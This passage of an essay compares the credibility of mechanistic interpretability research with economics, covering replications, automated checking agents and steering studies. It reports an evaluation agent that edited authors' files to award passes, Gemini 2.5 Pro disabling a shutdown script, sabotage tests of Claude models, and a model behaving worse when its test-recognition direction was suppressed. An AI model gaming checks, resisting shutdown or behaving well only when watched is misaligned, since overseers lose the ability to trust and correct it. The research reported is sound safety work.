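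The paper nevertheless proposes one, which it calls continuous reviewing. Researchers would post replications, failed attempts, criticisms and partial results on a shared platform at any time after a paper appears. Such material is currently scattered across forums, social media and private messages. Someone who thinks every circuit paper should include a certain test, for example, would open a page proposing it, with evidence, and others would argue for or against it. Professional auditors could later draw on the guidelines that survive this debate.

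The platform would also link each claim to the assumptions and experiments it depends on. If a later experiment showed that an assumption was false, the platform would mark every claim that relied on it as doubtful and alert the people following those claims. This would make numbered assumptions much more useful. By contrast, an economist who learns that an instrument is invalid has to track down all the studies that used it.

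The proposal has no users yet, and it acknowledges that everything depends on getting some and that checking small parts of other people's papers currently brings little prestige. The hope is that public profiles of reviews and replications will work like a programmer's portfolio, but that requires employers to read them. Continuous review also doesn't oblige the original author to reply. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, the founding statement of a replication group, questions whether someone with 50 papers can reasonably answer every criticism of them for years.

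### Who gets credit for checking?

Researchers have been able to publish replications through the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge for many years. In 2026 BlackboxNLP announced a similar challenge for interpretability. It invited entrants to strengthen a paper's baselines, remove parts of its method to see which ones matter, try it on other models, or change how it measures success. The organisers say they want to enrich earlier work rather than question its validity, and they encourage negative results. In their call for papers they acknowledge that such work is usually hard to publish.

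The same year, NeurIPS made the older challenge one of its official tracks. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires a study to pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The organisers may then select it for presentation at the conference in December 2026. Researchers can present studies that confirm earlier results as well as studies that fail to reproduce them. However, the track covers papers from leading conferences and journals since 2025, so it appears to exclude findings that a company has posted only on its own website.

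*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* calls for dedicated staff to replicate papers. The plan is to rebuild each experiment from the written description instead of rerunning the released code, then try other models, proper baselines and statistical tests. It predicts that most papers will hold up with at most a couple of very minor problems, and warns that a failed replication may be the replicator's mistake.

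They decided against offering bounties to volunteers, partly because the computing for even a minimal replication can cost thousands of dollars. Existing small grants don't cover that. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, reports 77 grants totalling just over $50,000, or about $650 each. Most paid for computing for people who were testing models, training small ones or replicating safety research.

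Researchers also replicate a result when doing so helps promote their own work. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) presents a way to trace circuits through a model's ordinary neurons, and reproduces findings that Anthropic had obtained with specially trained features. Agreement between two different methods is stronger evidence than a rerun of the same code. But researchers promoting a method have little reason to look for findings it fails to reproduce.

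### When the model belongs to a company

In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. After a first line ending in "had to grab it", the model finished the next line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and added one for another word, the ending changed, but only if they intervened at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, adding the feature for a chosen word made the line end with that word 70 per cent of the time.

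Outsiders can't repeat this experiment because the model and its dictionary of 30 million features are proprietary, and the published account doesn't say how strong the interventions were. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, therefore tried the idea on four small open models, using public feature dictionaries and one consumer graphics card. Intervening at the line break strongly affected the next word but didn't change the rhyme. In one model, 703 of 720 lines began with the added word.

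A null result might have meant only that the public dictionaries lacked the right features. So Jacopin dropped the features and replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem identical except for its rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could be due to chance.

None of this refutes Anthropic's finding. The largest model Jacopin tested had 2.6 billion weights, and other researchers have reported that planning gets stronger as models grow. An earlier version of the paper nevertheless concluded that the small models improvise. Reviewers objected, and Jacopin now says that the experiments did "not recover" planning. Jacopin also added a new set of random controls after another reviewer's objection. Referees in this field can insist on careful causal claims, but here they could do so only with Jacopin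 and had no way to ask Anthropic for a steering strength.

Anthropic would probably lose little even if a critic refuted the result. People buy access to Claude for what it does, regardless of how it finds a rhyme. A company has more to lose when it relies on a method, for instance to monitor its own models. One reader of the replication group's principles suggested that companies probably test such methods privately before adopting them. The group's founder doubted it, and pointed out that nobody outside would learn the results. Private testing would also favour methods with an immediate use over findings that mainly shape how people think about AI.

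### Agents that rerun the code

AI agents could make checking research take much less effort. Bai and colleagues built an agent called MechEvalAgent and tried it on 30 pieces of interpretability research. Ten were replications of known results by other AI agents, ten were those agents' work on open questions, and ten were written by people. MechEvalAgent compared the claims with the evidence, ran the code, tried to reproduce the results and tested whether the findings held for new models or data.

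More than 90 per cent of the pieces had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80 per cent had at least one mismatch between their plans, claims and evidence. These rates should not be read as failure rates for published science, because agents had written two-thirds of the sample and a piece failed a check if it failed in any of three runs. Many of the faults were mundane, such as missing software packages.

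Three of the paper's authors also reviewed the pieces, one author to each, with the same checklists.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Problems the human reviewers found | 87 |
| Of these, problems MechEvalAgent also found | 67 |
| Further problems only MechEvalAgent found | 51 |
| Average time for a human review | 2.2 hours |
| Typical time for MechEvalAgent | Under 30 minutes for agents' work, about an hour for people's |

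Some of the 51 reflected different readings of the checklist, such as whether repeated blocks of code count as redundant. Others were serious. One report gave a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it came from only the first 20 examples, and the full data gave 0.72. Another said the evidence "strongly supports" a circuit that had retained −4.2 per cent of the model's performance. The released code for one human-written paper lacked two of its experiments. The full evaluator, which ran the code, agreed with the human reviewers more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 45 per cent for versions that could only read it.

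MechEvalAgent also needed oversight. In early runs it sometimes edited an author's files so that it could award a pass, even though it was instructed not to. Stricter prompts and limits on file access largely stopped this.

For now, such a tool is closer to an economics journal's data editor than to a seminar audience. It can establish that the code produces the reported score, but a circuit could pass every item on the list even if another circuit is equally good. Researchers could extend the list, though. An agent could spend an hour searching for a second circuit or a damaging set of components, whereas an economics referee can't run comparable tests on a labour market. MechEvalAgent came close to this in one project, when it reported that removing the claimed circuit had done only 0.73 times as much damage as removing components at random.

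### Would cheap research swamp cheap checking?

The same technology also produces papers. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) describes a system of agents that proposes hypotheses about AI models, runs the experiments and reviews its own results. The system draws on a database of 13,000 studies and a library of 32 methods. In one case study, it set one attention head in a small model to zero. The model's accuracy in reporting what another person believes fell from 0.86 to 0.34, while its accuracy about the facts stayed at 0.71. The paper treats this as confirmation of what the head does.

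Other explanations of what the head does could predict the same drop. The system does check that a conclusion holds with a different method, data or model before accepting it, much as Leamer wanted economists to do, but a wrong conclusion can also pass these checks. Agents that learn from the existing literature are likely to copy its standards, and they can publish much faster than people.

A conference could respond by requiring every submission to pass an automated rerun before a person reads it. Reviewers would then have more time for the causal argument. But authors might run the same checker privately and revise until they passed, as some economists seem to have done with tests of instrument strength. The conference could make this harder by keeping some tests secret or having the agent devise new ones for each paper. NeurIPS already invites papers on automated replication to its reproducibility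 track, so evidence on how well such defences work may come fairly soon.

### Does anyone outside the field need the answer?

In the 1970s, officials at the US Department of Labor needed to know whether training programmes raised people's incomes, and they couldn't find out without a causal comparison. Officials who assess AI models can often do without one, because they can test a model's behaviour without a theory of its internals. For example, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested pre-release versions of two Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, for a tendency to sabotage safety research. It tested whether the models would sabotage research tasks unprompted, and whether they would continue an attempt at sabotage when started partway through it.

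The case for examining a model's internals is strongest when its behaviour may mislead, for example because it recognises that it is being tested. Developers have begun to use interpretability in such cases. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* cites a practical application of steering from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the developer's report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's researchers weakened internal directions that they associated with recognising a test, and checked whether the model then behaved worse.

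An evaluator who wants to rely on such an experiment has to ask what explains the result, which is an identification question. If behaviour stays good, the model may be trustworthy when it thinks nobody is testing it, or the researchers may have weakened the wrong direction. If behaviour gets worse, the model may have been behaving well only because it thought it was being tested, or the intervention may have damaged something else. The evaluator therefore needs to know which explanations the developer has ruled out, and how. This puts the evaluator in a position much closer to the Labor Department's than a behavioural test does.

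Regulators seem further from asking such questions. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* argues that people responsible for medical or financial systems can't use the field's findings because they have no way to certify them. But it leaves open who would govern the standards, how anyone would enforce them, and how auditors could test the largest models at a reasonable cost. It names no regulator that has rejected an interpretability result for lack of such standards, so regulatory demand for them is still mostly a forecast. Evaluators also have a reason to spend their time on other methods, since the tool that helped an investigator most in the AuditBench experiments did not look inside the model.

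Government evaluators who see a model before its release could refuse to count an interpretability result as evidence of safety until the developer names the rival explanations and lets them run an experiment to tell these apart. A few such refusals might influence developers more than a new line in a conference checklist. But UK AISI tested the Claude models in collaboration with Anthropic, and an evaluator who depends on a developer's cooperation has to negotiate for each experiment. The Labor Department had more control because it was paying for the programmes it evaluated and could make random assignment part of the next one.

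## Would interpretability end up with credible but narrow answers?

Some economists complained that stricter standards had drawn their colleagues towards small questions with clean answers. However, much interpretability research was already narrow before anyone proposed such standards. For example, Wang and colleagues described the "John and Mary" circuit in 2022, about three years before the first proposals for disclosure rules, and their account covers only one kind of sentence, written from 15 templates, in one small model.

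Many later studies have stayed close to that pattern. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* reports that much research uses simplified tasks and small models. It also reports that many studies look only at a model's prediction of a single next word, although people mostly use models to write whole passages. Mueller and colleagues note that researchers have studied GPT-2 small extensively, but warn that larger models may work in qualitatively different ways. In October 2026, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* still used GPT-2 small for three of its tasks, including the "John and Mary" sentences. These are examples and researchers' judgements, not counts, so they don't show what share of the field is narrow.

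This narrowness is also worse than the kind economists argued about. A valid instrument gives a reliable answer for a limited group of people, whereas the "John and Mary" circuit failed a completeness test even on its own templates. Stricter standards could therefore improve the field's answers even if its questions stayed narrow.

They could also make the questions smaller. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* could list every rival explanation only because its networks were tiny. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures researchers can devise. His team met a somewhat stricter test than Wang and colleagues had used, with circuits of about half a dozen neurons and attention channels instead of two dozen whole heads. But Gao's team did this by training new models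 to be easier to interpret. He thinks the approach can probably be extended to existing models.

Requiring authors only to state their assumptions creates less of this pressure, because they can make a modest claim about a large model. But readers still don't know how far the finding extends.

### Circuits on new prompts

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four standard tasks. Each variant kept the task but changed the wording, complexity or subject matter, for example by adding a third person to the "John and Mary" sentences. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. The table counts pairs of variants across three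 models, the largest with 8 billion weights.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John and Mary" sentences | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The box task supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the total mostly reflects that task. A failure in this table can be small, but some were large. In one model, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

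Using more varied prompts doesn't solve the problem alone. Rai and colleagues mixed addition and box prompts in equal numbers, and the usual method returned one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Circuits found separately had scored 0.92 and 0.60 on their own tasks, but −0.17 and 0.12 on each other's. Nearly all the connections in the mixed circuit were also in one or both of the separate circuits. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit's high scores might think she had found one general mechanism when she had combined two. Rai and colleagues suggest first grouping prompts by which connections matter for them, then finding a circuit for each group. An economist who suspects that an effect has been averaged across two kinds of people usually has much less information for separating them.

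### Steering in new settings

Doubts about steering go back at least to 2024. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a study from that year by Tan and colleagues, in which the effect of steering varied greatly between prompts and was often the opposite of what the researchers intended.

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) retested three steering methods on up to 36 models, because the original studies had used only a handful. One method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by comparing a model's word probabilities at its last layer with those at an earlier one. The original results covered only the first generation of Llama models. Da Silva and colleagues tried DoLa on ten models with the best settings they could find. On the main measure of a truthfulness test, two models improved, five stayed the same and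 three got worse. DoLa is based on the assumption that factual knowledge builds up gradually across layers. In the models the paper plots, the probabilities of right and wrong answers jumped at the same layer, so comparing the last layer with earlier ones gave little information.

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) is more encouraging. It separates two easily confused questions: whether steering works in a given setting, and whether a direction built in one setting works in another. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as an appeal to a Stanford professor's authority, and steered the models towards mentioning the hint in their written reasoning.

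Steering worked reliably only in the largest of the three models. There it raised the rate at which the model mentioned the hint by 26 percentage points on one set of questions, 10 on another and 6 on a third. But it hardly mattered which questions or hints the researchers had used to build the direction. In a second model, directions built from question sets where steering did nothing still had an effect on the one set where steering worked. A researcher who tested a direction on only one model and one set of questions could have reported either a success or a failure, depending on which they chose.

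Nguyen and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that steering simply made the model rely more on the hint. On the questions with the largest effect, the model chose the hinted answer 32 per cent of the time before steering and 35 per cent after. The share of those cases in which it did not mention the hint fell from 31 to 5 per cent.

Directions for other behaviours may also work on data they weren't built from. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), a direction built only from mathematics problems shifted models' stated confidence on three other sets of questions.

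### From one model to another

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, took a direction that makes one model refuse requests and carried it into another. They used 11 models from five families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. For each pair, they ran the same prompts through both models and fitted a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's. They scored the result by

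recovery = (refusals with the carried direction − refusals with none) ÷ (refusals with the model's own direction − refusals with none)

| Prompts used to fit the map | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Mathematics problems only | 2% |
| Ordinary questions | 54% |
| Ordinary questions plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests | 102% |

Random directions recovered at most 1 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues also proved why the choice of prompts matters. If the two models correspond linearly on the prompts used, the carried direction can go wrong only through the part of it that those prompts fail to cover. They measure this with a coverage score,

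c = ‖δS‖ ÷ ‖δ‖

where δ is the direction in the first model and δS is what remains of it after S shrinks the parts along which the prompts hardly vary. A score near 1 means that the prompts cover the direction well. The score needs no labelled examples from the second model, and it tracked recovery across more than 16,000 runs.

Gaps in coverage can be easy to miss. The ordinary questions included 600 from a science test, yet a direction for recognising correct answers recovered only 16 per cent of its benefit on that test. The map was fitted only to questions, while the direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer.

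When a direction taken from one model causes refusals in another, this shows that both models respond to the direction, but not that they normally produce refusals through the same process. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) gives a reason for caution. It compared the activations of 16 models on 800 reasoning problems, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The score was 0.875 in the layers before a probe could tell whether the answer would be correct, and 0.274 in the layers after. Even the high score may be weak evidence of what the models learned, because in a separate comparison networks with random weights scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612.

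Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are harder to compare across models, since even SAEs trained on the same model and data learn different ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports one large case in which only 30 per cent of the features matched. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that the stable features, which recur across SAEs, contribute most of the SAEs' usefulness, and that the unstable ones fall within regions of activation space that also recur.

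In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) avoided the matching problem by training one dictionary of features for four small models at once. It explained 96.6 per cent as much of the variation in activations as separate SAEs did. This shows that a common dictionary is possible, which is all Ognev and colleagues claim. It doesn't show that the models already used the same features, because the training rewarded features that suited all four.

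Evaluations of the methods themselves may not generalize either. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested four interpretability techniques on 61 models with planted quirks. How easily the techniques exposed a quirk depended strongly on how the researchers had trained it into the model. The ranking of training methods by how easily their quirks were exposed rarely held for another kind of quirk or another base model.

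### The pragmatic turn

In late 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, explained the decision in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), the day after publishing the essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Under the new approach, a researcher first chooses a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then finds a proxy task, which is a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for the goal. The researcher tries the simplest methods first.

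The team's own work on SAEs was one reason for the change. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged its progress largely by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations. The researchers could not tell from better scores whether SAEs were useful. They learned more from tasks with a clear outcome. For example, they had expected probes built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They still think SAEs are good for discovering things nobody was looking for.

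Their main success story is Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that had shown no misaligned behaviour in the company's tests. When researchers suppressed the direction associated with recognising a test, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The essay concedes that the direction might contain something related to misbehaviour, though its authors doubt it.

Another example did not use the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

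This approach discourages work in narrow settings. The team holds work on toy models, GPT-2 small and planted behaviours to a higher standard because it may uncover quirks that don't generalise. But a proxy can also be narrow. The essay warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching open admissions such as "I should lie now" and still miss strategic deception.

### The case for full mechanisms

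Gao compares pragmatic work to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a small and possibly misleading clue, whereas a proper debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future AI to look very different from current models, and someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

One reader replied that an AI system contains far more detail than a person could hold in mind, and that any part left unexamined might overturn the explanation. Another asked whether mechanistic explanations might exist for each small region of possible inputs but not for all inputs together. Rai and colleagues' results make that a serious possibility, at least for some tasks.

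The pragmatic standard also influences what people study. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that judging interpretability against methods that ignore a model's internals will favour work that beats those methods, which may not be the work that produces understanding. Gao sees a different problem. A circuit that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than an earlier one that passed a weaker test, so researchers have little reason to do the extra work. He wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

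After SAE probes failed on unfamiliar data, the DeepMind team gave SAEs a lower priority. Joshi and colleagues, who want researchers to show why success on a proxy should carry over, instead think the training data had left open which features would generalise, and would look for data or constraints that settle it. They add that different uses need different amounts of identification. Steering a model may only require finding a group of directions that together contain a concept, while editing one piece of knowledge requires separating it from its neighbours.

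Armstrong and colleagues' coverage score shows what a useful condition could look like. Researchers can calculate it before relying on a direction carried from one model to another by a linear map. A low score means that the prompts used to fit the map leave much of the direction uncovered. So far the score applies only to linear maps between models and a few simple directions, so it is far from a general theory of when proxies can be trusted.

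### A familiar dispute, with the sides rearranged

Gao's argument resembles the case for structural models in economics. Heckman and others wanted to understand how people make decisions so that they could predict the effects of untried policies. The DeepMind team, like Angrist and Pischke, prefers a limited result that has passed a clear test to an ambitious account that nobody can check. The record in economics is a reason to be less optimistic than Gao. Merger simulations modeled how firms were supposed to behave, but they still often predicted prices badly.

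The two disputes differ in which side starts with the question. Deaton complained that economists let their instruments determine what they estimated. The pragmatists in interpretability choose a goal first and will use any method that serves it, which is close to what Heckman and Urzua asked of economists. The disputes also differ in which side studies larger subjects. Structural economists took on mergers and national policies, while the interpretability researchers who want full mechanisms often have to work on the smallest models.

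Interpretability researchers also have more control than economists over how narrow their findings are. An economist using the draft lottery could not choose which men the draft would affect, but a researcher who has tested a circuit on one template can write another. Armstrong and colleagues' study covered 110 pairs of models, and a natural experiment could rarely be replicated that many times. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* argues that even if automated tools could analyse every new model from scratch, researchers would still need a theory of which models are alike, if only to make sense of all the results.

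Neither camp can test its findings on models that don't exist yet, just as economists can't observe a policy's effects before anyone adopts it. But interpretability researchers can publish a prediction about the next model and check it when that model is released. New open models appear several times a year, so researchers can check their predictions sooner than an economist forecasting the effects of a merger, who may wait years.
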